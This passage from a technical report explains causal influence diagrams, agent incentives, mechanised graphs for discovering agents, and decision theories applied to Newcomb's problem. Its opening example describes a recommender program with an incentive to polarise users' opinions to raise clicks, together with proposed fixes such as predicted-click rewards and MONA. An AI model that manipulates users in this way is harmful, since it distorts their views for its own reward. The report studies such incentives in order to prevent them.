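Neutral posts lead to a click rate of 50% and political posts to 70%, so the best policy is to show political posts. If we kept the political posts but gave the user the moderate opinions that neutral posts would have produced, the click rate would fall to 40%. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. It has no such incentive on the original opinions because it cannot affect them, although controlling them could be valuable.

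An instrumental control incentive doesn't always lead an agent to change the variable. If polarised users clicked on only 45% of political posts, the best policy would be to show neutral posts and leave the user moderate. The incentive would remain, because polarising the user would reduce clicks on those neutral posts from 50% to 30%.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so the diagram has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the utility. In the example, the model predicts the click rates of a moderate user, 50% for neutral posts and 40% for political ones, so the program does best by showing neutral posts. The program still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to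 choose posts that the user would like.

The redesign only works if the prediction doesn't already include the effect of earlier posts on the user. One suggested way to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The redesign also doesn't stop posts from changing opinions. If moderate users preferred political posts, the program would show them those posts and polarise them as a side effect.

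Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph can't show how strong an incentive is. A path through the user's opinions looks the same whether polarising the user raises the click rate by 30 percentage points or by 0.01.

### Several decisions

The criteria so far apply to a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the criterion for value of information to a large class of diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best policy for each one without knowing which policies it followed at the earlier ones. Every diagram that satisfies the no-forgetting assumption is soluble, and so are some others in which the agent forgets things it doesn't need. The pig farmer without records is outside this class, because the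 meaning of the third test depends on the farmer's earlier injection policy.

An analyst can simplify a soluble diagram by deleting, one at a time, the links from observations that are not requisite. Deleting one link can make another observation nonrequisite, so the analyst continues until no such links remain. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. The deletions never lower the best expected utility. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if a link from a chance node remains, the observation has positive value in at least one model.

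The construction with matching coins can fail here because the agent may see the coin again before its last decision and match it then, so it doesn't need to see it before the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore add a second task. A coin picks one of two sealed envelopes, each containing a 0 or a 1 at random. The agent first opens one envelope. It then sees the coin, remembers what it opened and read, and names an envelope and a number. It gets one point for naming the envelope the coin picked, and another if the number matches the contents of the envelope it named.

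An agent that sees the coin before opening an envelope always gets two points. An agent that doesn't will open the wrong envelope half the time. When it does, its best response is to name the right envelope and guess the number, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is 1.75, so seeing the coin early is worth a quarter of a point.

Their result covers observations of chance nodes but not memories of past decisions. In the earlier example, an agent presses a button twice and gets the highest reward for pressing right both times. The link from the first press to the second remains after the deletions, but the agent gains nothing by remembering the first press, because it can plan to press right twice.

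In an insoluble decision problem, an agent can use an earlier decision to pass information to a later one. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a problem in which the first decision can depend on a coin, the second can depend only on the first, and the agent gets 1 if the second matches the coin. Observing the first decision before making the second raises the best expected utility from 0.5 to 1, because the agent can use the first decision to record the coin.

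In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a criterion that can rule out an observation's value in some insoluble diagrams where simpler tests can't, but nobody had proved it complete. Carey and colleagues showed in 2024 that one of its conditions is necessary, in the sense that if no observation in a diagram meets it, and the simpler tests don't apply either, every observation has value in some model. They left open whether the other conditions are necessary.

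Completeness is difficult to prove because agents can find unexpected ways to pass information along. In one example, the agent makes a decision, then repeats or reverses it at the next decision depending on what it observed. At a later decision that has no link to the observation, the agent can recover it by comparing the two earlier decisions. A proof would need a model in which the agent cannot pass information along in such ways.

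In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how valuable information can be in a decision tree whose probabilities are fixed but whose payoffs can be any non-negative numbers. They measure this value as the ratio of the best expected score with the information to the best without it. For a doctor without a test, seeing the infection gives a ratio of 94/76, or about 1.24. Other scores could raise this ratio to 2, but no higher. It reaches 2 if treating an infected patient scores 70, leaving a healthy one untreated scores 30, and mistakes score nothing, because the expected score then rises from 21 to 42. Berker and colleagues prove that computing the maximum ratio is NP-complete for perfect information. Computing it for perfect memory is harder still, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

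Van Merwijk and colleagues left value of control and the two incentives for future work. The single-decision criteria still apply to one action at a time if the policy for the later actions is fixed. *MONA* (2025) applies them this way to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over a series of actions. An ordinary reinforcement learner choosing an action can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA instead trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. This limits the incentive to that reward, the approval and the next state, even though the action can still affect later states.

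## Can the agent's policy itself be a variable in the diagram?

An ordinary causal influence diagram has a node for the doctor's treatment but not for the doctor's policy. The policy, such as "treat if the test is positive", is the solution to the problem. The best policy depends on facts about the clinic. If the infection rate fell from 30% to 10% and the doctor heard about it, the doctor would stop treating patients who test positive. No arrow can show this dependence because neither the infection rate nor the policy has a node.

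A mechanised diagram adds these nodes. Each ordinary variable V gets one extra parent, a mechanism node written $\tilde{V}$, whose value sets the probability distribution of V given V's other parents. In the medical example, $\tilde{G}$ is the infection rate, $\tilde{T}$ the test's error rates, $\tilde{U}$ the table of health scores and $\tilde{A}$ the doctor's policy. (A mapping variable, by contrast, fixes how one particular patient would respond.)

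Mechanism nodes can have arrows to each other. Because the doctor reacts to the lower infection rate, the diagram has an arrow $\tilde{G}\to\tilde{A}$, which means that the doctor's whole rule depends on how common the infection is. This arrow represents a different kind of knowledge from the information link T → A, which lets the doctor treat patients differently depending on their results.

An agent can need to know a variable's mechanism without observing its value, and vice versa. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a graphical test for whether the mechanism of a variable Y can matter to a policy. The test adds a new parent to Y and checks whether A and its parents d-separate that new parent from every utility node that A can affect. If they don't, changing Y's mechanism changes the best policy in at least one model with the same graph. By this test, the infection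 rate can matter to a doctor who sees only the test result, even though the doctor never learns who is infected. A doctor who sees the infection directly should treat exactly the infected patients at any infection rate, so that doctor's diagram has the link G → A but no arrow $\tilde{G}\to\tilde{A}$.

An intervention can also be on either an ordinary variable or a mechanism. Secretly curing one patient before the test is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The doctor's policy stays the same, although the treatment may change because the test result does. A vaccine that makes the infection rare is an intervention on a mechanism, and if the doctor knows this, the policy itself changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the same situation occurs many times. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through all the repetitions, so the agent can learn about it and adapt, whereas an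 intervention on an ordinary variable affects one repetition, after the agent has settled on its policy.

Causal models commonly assume that mechanisms don't respond to each other. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law however mountainous a country is. But a policy does respond to other mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues use this to identify agents.

### The mouse and the cheese

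Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

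In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right (A), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary graph is A → X → U. The mechanism of X is the iciness, p, and the mechanism of U is the distribution of the cheese, q.

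If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3. The table shows how the chance of finding the cheese by choosing right depends on the two mechanisms:

| | Cheese usually on the right (q = 0.9) | Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually goes where it chooses (p = 0.75) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
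| Mouse usually slips to the other side (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The mouse should choose right in the two cases with 0.7 and left in the other two.

An experimenter who doesn't know that the mouse is an agent can discover this in three steps. The first is to find all the arrows, including those between mechanisms. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, varies W, and sees whether V changes. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left changes the policy of a mouse that knows about the move, so there is an arrow $\tilde{U}\to\tilde{A}$. Changing the iciness also changes the policy, so there is an arrow $\tilde{X}\to\tilde{A}$.

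The second step separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this has no reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only because of the cheese. The same test for U cuts it off from its children, but U has none, so the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. The experimenter must also check that the mouse adapts because its choice has effects. If its position no longer depended on its choice, the mouse would stop adapting to the cheese too.

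Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism arrow $\tilde{W}\to\tilde{V}$ terminal if $\tilde{V}$ can respond to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter cuts W off from its children, but never responds after the experimenter cuts V off from its children. In the example, $\tilde{U}\to\tilde{A}$ is terminal and $\tilde{X}\to\tilde{A}$ is not.

The last step is to identify each variable's type. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. In this example, A is the decision, U is the utility and X is a chance node. Removing the mechanism nodes then gives the causal influence diagram for the mouse.

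### Does a thermostat adapt?

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat machine-learning systems the same way. A trained reinforcement learner's policy usually doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects, but retraining the system in the changed environment would produce a different policy. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally does not. An arrow into the policy node can represent what a designer or a training process has learned about the world, even if the finished system could never learn it.

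The classification also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility.

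Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right diagram under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic function. Agents must know about every such change, because an animal that doesn't notice that the cheese has moved would look like one that doesn't want cheese. They must also respond optimally in every situation they could face, and break ties in a fixed order so that they switch policies only when they have a reason to. Terminal arrows may point only into the mechanisms of decisions.

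The procedure also assumes that different agents have different utilities. If a robot and a person share a utility, the procedure classifies them as a single agent.

Mechanism arrows can also reveal a problem that the ordinary diagram does not show. For example, Everitt and colleagues propose using predicted clicks to reward the program that recommends posts. If the predictions come from past data about users, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the predictions, and therefore the program's policy. The mechanised diagram shows this as a path from the mechanism of users' later opinions, through the mechanism of the utility, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on the ordinary diagram only if no arrows point into the mechanisms of its chance and utility nodes.

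The procedure can also fail when a policy has arrows out of it. Suppose a red agent's action affects a blue agent's utility but not the red agent's own, while the blue agent's action affects the red agent's utility. The red agent's utility is not a descendant of its action. But the blue agent adapts to the red agent's policy, so the red agent's policy affects its utility through the blue agent's policy and action. The proof assumes that agents don't exploit such paths, and the procedure misclassifies the red agent's action as a chance node. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to influence their utility this way.

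### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute about this kind of influence concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

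| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the action A and the prediction P both have arrows to the money U, and no arrow connects A and P. The prediction is not a descendant of the action, so in this graph the choice has no effect on it. Let m be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000m dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

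The calculation comes out differently if you treat your own action as evidence about the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{one box}]=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{both boxes}]=0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory's recommendation is based only on what the action would cause, so it recommends taking both.

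The usual graph cannot represent the predictor's accuracy. The only path between A and P goes through the collider U, so the action and the prediction are independent in any causal Bayesian network with this graph. The same independence follows from Heckerman and Shachter's inference that a variable unresponsive to the decisions is independent of them. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) traces this independence to two principles that Spohn finds in most decision theory, namely that the agent's model contains no probabilities for the actions under consideration and no causes of them. Causal decision theorists don't deny that the predictor is accurate, but they leave the correlation between action and prediction out of the calculation.

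### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the correlation back by adding mechanism nodes. The predictor has learned something about how you make decisions, so an arrow runs from your policy to the mechanism of the prediction:

$$A\leftarrow\tilde{A}\to\tilde{P}\to P$$

The arrows from A and P to U do not change. All the arrows are causal and none goes backwards in time, but the action and the prediction now have a common cause.

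The two decision theories correspond to different operations on this graph. Evidential decision theory conditions on A. The action is then evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction, and the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 dollars for taking both. Causal decision theory intervenes on A, which deletes the arrow from $\tilde{A}$ to A. The action then provides no evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes is better by 1,000 dollars.

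A third possibility is to intervene on the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde{A}=\tilde{a})]$$

Choosing a policy changes both the action and the prediction, whereas choosing only an action leaves the prediction unchanged. The expected payoff is 990,000 for a policy of taking one box and 11,000 for a policy of taking both, the same as when conditioning on the action.

In principle, one could measure both effects in randomised trials. Suppose an experimenter told people at the last moment which boxes to take, and the predictor couldn't foresee the instruction. Those who took both boxes would win $1,000 more on average. If the experimenter instead gave people a lasting policy before the predictor studied them, those with the one-box policy would win $979,000 more on average. People who favour taking one box and people who favour taking both can accept these results. They disagree about which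 intervention a person in front of the boxes should consider.

A variant with two transparent boxes separates the theories further. You can see whether the million is there, and the predictor put it in only if it expected you to take one box on seeing it. The diagram gets an information link from P to A. Suppose you see the million. Once you condition on what you see, your action tells you nothing more about the contents, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor usually anticipates this, so people who follow either theory usually find the second box empty. They win $11,000 on average. Someone whose policy is to take one box when it is full, and both when it is empty, wins

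$$0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000=990{,}010$$

To reach this policy, the agent must both intervene on the policy node and leave what it sees out of the calculation, because conditioning on a full box would again remove the advantage of having been predictable. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if it evaluates policies without conditioning on current observations. The observation principle gives another reason to leave the observation out, since the prediction is responsive to the choice of policy and an agent can't observe a responsive variable before choosing.

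The puzzle is inconsistent if the predictor must predict what you will actually do, because you could make the prediction wrong by taking one box only when the million is missing. The graph would also contain a cycle, since the action would affect the prediction and the prediction would affect the action. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle by making predictions depend on policies. The predictor can then be right about what you would do on seeing a full box even if the box turns out to be empty.

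### Is the decision a common cause?

Spohn defends taking one box while claiming to remain a causal decision theorist. He had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976. His graphs distinguish the decision from the action that carries it out, which most diagrams combine in a single node. The decision is a mental state made up of beliefs, desires and the resulting intention, and it can have effects besides the action.

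He starts with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner detects, by midnight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. By noon the scanner has already given its reading, so you would have no reason to drink. If you know this in advance, it seems you can't form the intention.

Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight. The decision then causes both the reading and the drinking, and a decision to drink has better effects than a decision not to. If the graph leaves out the decision node, the decision's two effects are still correlated, and Spohn represents this correlation with a "shadow arrow" from drinking to the reading. The arrow stands for the omitted common cause, though it looks like causation backwards in time.

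He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Your decision causes your action and also influences the prediction, so changing your decision would change the prediction, and you should decide to take one box. This conclusion depends on your decision being the common cause of the action and the prediction. Ellery Eells had proposed in 1982 that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and your decision. In that case, once you know your own beliefs and desires, you learn nothing more about that factor from your action, and taking both boxes is better.

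Spohn draws the same contrast in the smoking example. He agrees with other causal decision theorists that there is no point in abstaining if a gene causes the cancer. But if the desire to smoke itself caused the cancer, he says, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem people normally hear about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. It is therefore hard to see how their decision could have influenced the prediction. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along, and discover this commitment by deliberating. He compares it to a belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which someone can hold for years without thinking about it. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

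### Why causal decision theorists still take both boxes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Someone who expects to face the problem has good reason to become disposed to take one box, because that disposition will affect the prediction. But this doesn't make taking one box rational once the prediction has been made.

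One can draw this reply by splitting the policy into two nodes, one for the disposition that the predictor studied and one for the policy you adopt in front of the boxes. The earlier disposition influences both the prediction and the later policy, but no arrow runs from the later policy to the prediction. Intervening on the later policy therefore doesn't change the prediction, and taking both boxes again gets you $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the graph with a single policy node is wrong because you can no longer influence the prediction.

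The reply applies even if the predictor is never wrong. In that case, a person who takes one box always gets $1,000,000, but would have got $1,001,000 by taking both, given what was in the box.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent that does what it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to doing, even though it never made the commitment. An accurate predictor will have anticipated this too, so the agent usually gets the million. Spohn now rejects the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality, writing that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

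Causal decision theorists can answer that doing well on average under a policy doesn't show that the policy's last step benefits the agent. Splitting the node seems right if the agent can still depart from the disposition the predictor studied. If it can't, as with a program that runs exactly the code the predictor read, the two nodes always agree and there is less reason to separate them. But an intervention on the later node alone is still well defined, so the graph doesn't determine which node the agent should imagine changing.

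Defenders of evidential decision theory have also tried to justify two-boxing without causal concepts, using the "tickle defence". If you know your own policy, conditioning on it blocks the path from your action to the prediction, so your action gives no further evidence about the prediction. Eells developed this defence in terms of beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't know how these lead to a choice.

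### Two programs with the same output

Newcomb's predictor learns about you through some causal route, but other correlations don't seem to need one. Suppose two programmers who have never met write programs that compute the millionth digit of π by different methods. If both programs work, they print the same digit. Changing what one screen shows wouldn't change the other, and no past event made the digit what it is. Yet someone who doesn't know the digit can look at one screen and predict what the other shows.

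An ordinary causal graph has trouble representing this. In the graph, the outputs are independent given both programs, but they are still correlated in the beliefs of anyone who hasn't done the calculation. The correlation comes from uncertainty about mathematics, so it would disappear for someone who already knew the millionth digit. Background variables usually represent uncertainty about events instead.

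The problem matters for decisions when one of the programs is the agent. MacDermott and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. You know that the code gives you and your twin the same policy, but you can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

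Here the shared source code is a common cause, so a causal graph can represent the correlation. But intervening on your policy could mean two things. If the intervention changes only the copy of the program running in you, your twin's policy stays the same and defecting gains 1. If it changes the program's policy wherever the program runs, your twin's policy changes too, and cooperating gives 2 instead of 1. MacDermott and colleagues use the term logical-causal for a graph that represents the second intervention. It has an arrow from your policy to your twin's, even though no signal passes between you.

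Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, tells agents to choose as though they were setting the output of every copy of their decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as intervening on the policy in a logical-causal graph. This table compares five of the six theories they describe:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin |
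|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential: condition on the action | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal: intervene on the action | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential: condition on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal: intervene on the policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional: intervene on the policy in a logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

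The last two rows give different results in the twin case. An agent that chooses a policy instead of an action gets the million from the predictor, but it doesn't cooperate with its twin unless the graph also has the logical arrow.

Soares and Fallenstein had raised the underlying problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Causal decision theory requires a graph in which a single node represents the agent's action, and it evaluates an action by setting that node and following the effects. They accept that this may be a useful shortcut in practice, but doubt that it always identifies the best action. Their example is also a prisoner's dilemma. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, proposes keeping the causal arrows and adding non-causal knowledge to the graph separately, which also leads to taking one box.

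Nobody yet knows how an agent could learn where the logical arrows go. A trial can assign different policies to different people, but it can't change the millionth digit of π or the output of a given piece of code everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality, which doesn't exist. They suggest that the updateless evidential theory can probably substitute for functional decision theory, because it gives the same answers in all three problems and needs only correlations between policies and outcomes. The two theories seem to differ mainly on cases such as the smoking gene, which some philosophers doubt are well defined.

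## Do the arrows describe the world or the agent's beliefs?

Suppose a second doctor at the clinic draws the medical diagram with one arrow reversed, T → G instead of G → T, believing that positive test results make people ill. The two doctors agree about how often each combination of infection and result occurs, so they treat the same patients and expect the same average score, 86.6. Whether the second doctor's diagram is wrong depends on what an arrow describes.

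For Heckerman and Shachter, it describes the beliefs of the person making the decision. Whether a variable responds to a decision is that person's judgement, as a probability is, and their definition of cause starts from such judgements. They call both people in their smoking example "correct", the one who blames smoking for lung cancer and the one who blames a gene, as long as each acts consistently with their own beliefs. On this subjective reading, the second doctor's diagram is correct if it matches what the doctor believes. (Under their definition, the reversed arrow makes a causal claim only if some decision can change the report, so suppose the doctors can tell a clerk what to type on it.)

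Everitt and colleagues use the arrows to represent causal relationships in the agent's environment. On this objective reading, the second doctor's diagram is false, because test results don't cause infections. But the standard method for finding the best policy uses a single diagram to represent both the world and what the agent knows about it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) explains that a diagram with several agents usually describes the objective world, and that all the agents are assumed to know that it does. The paper adds that the "ground truth" can also be read as the beliefs of an outside modeller.

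The second doctor's belief is still about the world, so the arrow means the same thing under the subjective and objective readings. The readings differ in what makes the diagram correct.

### Arrows as claims about regimes

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, gives the arrows a different meaning. He considers someone who must choose an action and has data about cases in which other people chose. He adds a node to the diagram, a regime indicator, which shows how a variable got its value. For the treatment, the indicator $F_A$ has no probability distribution and takes one of three values: somebody imposes treatment, somebody imposes no treatment, or the choice arises in the ordinary way.

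The simplest assumption that would let a doctor learn from hospital records is

$$U\perp F_A\mid A$$

This means that treated patients have the same distribution of health scores whether somebody imposed the treatment or it arose in the ordinary way, and likewise for untreated patients. Dawid warns that this is often hard to justify. It fails in the infection example if the doctors in the records treated exactly the patients who tested positive:

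| | Average score in the records | Average score if imposed on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 73.2 | 66 |
| Untreated | 95.9 | 76 |

The treated patients in the records were more likely to be infected than patients in general, and the untreated ones less likely. A weaker assumption does hold: scores don't depend on the regime once we know both the treatment and the test result. Treated patients who tested positive average 73.2 in the records, and patients who test positive would average the same if somebody treated everyone. The graph gives the same answer, because knowing A alone opens the collider $F_A$ → A ← T, but knowing T as well blocks the path through T to the infection and the score.

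On Dawid's reading, the causal content of a diagram consists entirely of such independences, and the direction of an arrow has no further causal meaning. His example is an instrumental variable, like the free samples in the PeptAid case, which helps predict who gets a treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. If only the treatment has a regime indicator, an arrow from the instrument to the treatment doesn't imply that one causes the other, because they could share a common cause.

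With a regime indicator only for A, the two doctors' diagrams imply the same independences and therefore the same causal claims. Expressing the disagreement requires a second indicator, $F_T$, for whether the laboratory or the clerk determines the report. The first doctor's diagram then implies that 30% of patients are infected in either regime. The second doctor's implies that 66% of patients with a positive report are infected in either regime, even if the clerk typed "positive" for everyone. Comparing infection rates in the two regimes would show which diagram is right.

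A claim that a distribution stays the same across regimes can describe either an agent's beliefs or frequencies in the world. Dawid writes in the first person, and his probabilities express his own uncertainty about what would happen if he acted. In this report, the claim is about frequencies in the world.

### When the readings lead to different advice

The two readings agree on the choice of treatment, since both diagrams recommend treating the patients who test positive. Now suppose the clerk offers to type "negative" on every report. The second doctor would then treat nobody, expecting the infection rate to fall to 5% and the average score to rise by 9.3 points. In fact, the rate would stay at 30% and the average score would fall by 10.6 points to 76.

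On the subjective reading, the doctor should accept, because refusing would be inconsistent with the doctor's own beliefs. On the objective reading, the doctor should refuse. On the regime reading, the doctor first needs a reason to think that the 5% figure, which comes from laboratory reports, also applies to typed ones. The records don't provide one, because they contain no typed reports.

The first two verdicts are compatible, because the first is about the doctor's consistency and the second is about the patients' health. We need the doctor's diagram to predict what the doctor will do, and an accurate diagram to predict what will happen to the patients.

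### A graph from preferences about interventions

If arrows express beliefs, we should be able to say what it means to hold such a belief. Savage did this for probabilities by proving that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with some subjective probability distribution. Several researchers have proved similar theorems for causal beliefs.

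In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) considers a decision maker who first sets some of the variables and then bets on the others. The decision maker is an econometrician's statistical model, not a person, and the axioms are rules that such a model ought to follow. The bets distinguish observing a variable from setting it. For example, a bet that a man earns over $100,000 a year may look better after learning that he chose to get a degree than after forcing him to get one, because choosing a degree is also evidence of ability.

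In this framework, X causes Y if changing X changes how the decision maker would bet on Y when every other variable is set to some fixed value. The second doctor would bet differently on the infection depending on what the clerk typed, but the first doctor wouldn't. This definition differs from Heckerman and Shachter's on whether the bet on a fair coin causes the win. If the model leaves out the coin, changing the bet doesn't change the chance of winning, so for Schenone the bet isn't a cause. It becomes one once the model includes the coin and we fix how it lands. For Heckerman and Shachter, the bet is a cause either way, because changing it changes whether you win a given toss.

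Schenone's three basic axioms are, roughly:

1. No variable causes itself through a chain of other variables.
2. Knowing some of a variable's causes never makes the rest of them uninformative about it.
3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the causes of both are known.

Axioms 2 and 3 must hold after every possible intervention. According to the theorem, the axioms hold exactly when a unique acyclic graph, with arrows from cause to effect, represents the decision maker's beliefs after every intervention. The two doctors therefore have different graphs even though they agree about every probability that doesn't involve an intervention.

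The third axiom, as worded in the 2020 version of the paper, needs a correction. It requires the two variables to stay independent whatever else is known besides their causes. That can't be right for colliders. Burglaries and earthquakes don't cause each other, but they become dependent once we know that the alarm is ringing, and a graph can easily represent this. The axiom holds if the additional variables include no effects of either variable.

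The theorem also relies on some background assumptions, including that every combination of values has positive probability. This excludes variables whose values are fully determined by their causes, such as the health score in the medical example. A little random variation in the scores would satisfy this assumption.

A much more demanding assumption is that the model leaves out no common causes. In Schenone's formulation, if X causes Y and everything else is set to a fixed value, the agent must make the same bets on Y whether it observes a value of X or sets X to that value. Suppose that half of the doctor's patients are old, that 50% of old patients and 10% of young ones are infected, and that old patients score 10 points less than young ones in the same condition. The diagram has no node for age. If the doctor observes that a patient is infected, the probability that the patient is old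 rises to five sixths. If somebody infects a patient chosen at random, that probability stays at one half. The expected score is therefore 3.3 points lower after observing an infection than after causing one, so the assumption fails.

Schenone's remedy is to add a node for an "unknown but possibly existing variable". But the decision maker needs preferences about what to bet when this variable takes a particular value, without knowing what the variable is. It is hard to see how a person could bet on such a term, even though a statistical model can easily include one, because nobody could settle the bet.

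Even with the first three axioms, the graph doesn't support Pearl's formula for interventions. That requires a fourth axiom, under which bets on a variable must be the same whether somebody set its causes to certain values or those values arose naturally. Dawid expresses the same kind of stability with regime indicators, but here it is a condition on the decision maker's beliefs. Someone who thinks that intervening in one place changes how variables elsewhere respond to their causes could satisfy the first three axioms but not the fourth.

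### Structural equations from preferences

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive structural equations and a utility function, as well as a graph, from an agent's preferences among interventions. These include conditional interventions such as "if the patient is infected, treat; otherwise do nothing".

An agent's indifference between two interventions can reveal its causal beliefs. Suppose a doctor is indifferent between treating an infected patient and treating the patient while also setting their health score to 80 by some other means. This suggests that the doctor expects treatment alone to produce a score of 80, so setting it separately would add nothing.

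Their first axiom is a general consistency condition, which provides probabilities and utilities. The other four say that:

- the background variables leave only one possible combination of values for the rest;
- after any intervention, each remaining variable has some value that passes the indifference test;
- setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing;
- the pattern of what affects what contains no cycles.

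An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the model's background variables, and a utility function such that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility.

The model is unique only if exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test, which requires the agent to care about many things. Suppose the doctor cares only about the health score, and the report's content doesn't affect it. For an infected patient with a positive result, the doctor is then indifferent between curing the infection, curing it while setting the report to "negative", and curing it while setting the report to "positive". We can infer from the doctor's preferences which results go with which infections, but not whether curing a patient would have changed the result, so the arrow G → T remains undetermined.

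Halpern and Piermont say that their first condition on the list rules out uncertainty about the equations. An agent can often move such uncertainty into a background variable, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug would help can make the patient's type a background variable and be certain of the equation that combines type and drug. But the doctor must then have preferences among actions that depend on the type, such as giving the drug only to patients it helps, even if nobody can observe the type.

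Uncertainty about an arrow's direction is harder to represent. A doctor could add a background variable that determines whether infections cause positive results or positive results cause infections. But if the doctor cares about both infection (G) and the test result (T), then G affects T in some circumstances and T affects G in others. The axiom against cycles rules this out because it applies to all circumstances taken together.

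### Weighing several graphs

An agent that is unsure of the graph can instead assign a probability to each candidate. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, give a version of Savage's theorem for this case. If the agent knew that graph g was correct, it could follow Pearl's rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility under $P_g(c\mid do(a))$, where c is the outcome. If it doesn't know, it averages over the candidates:

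$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=\sum_c u(c)\sum_g P(g)\,P_g(c\mid do(a))$$

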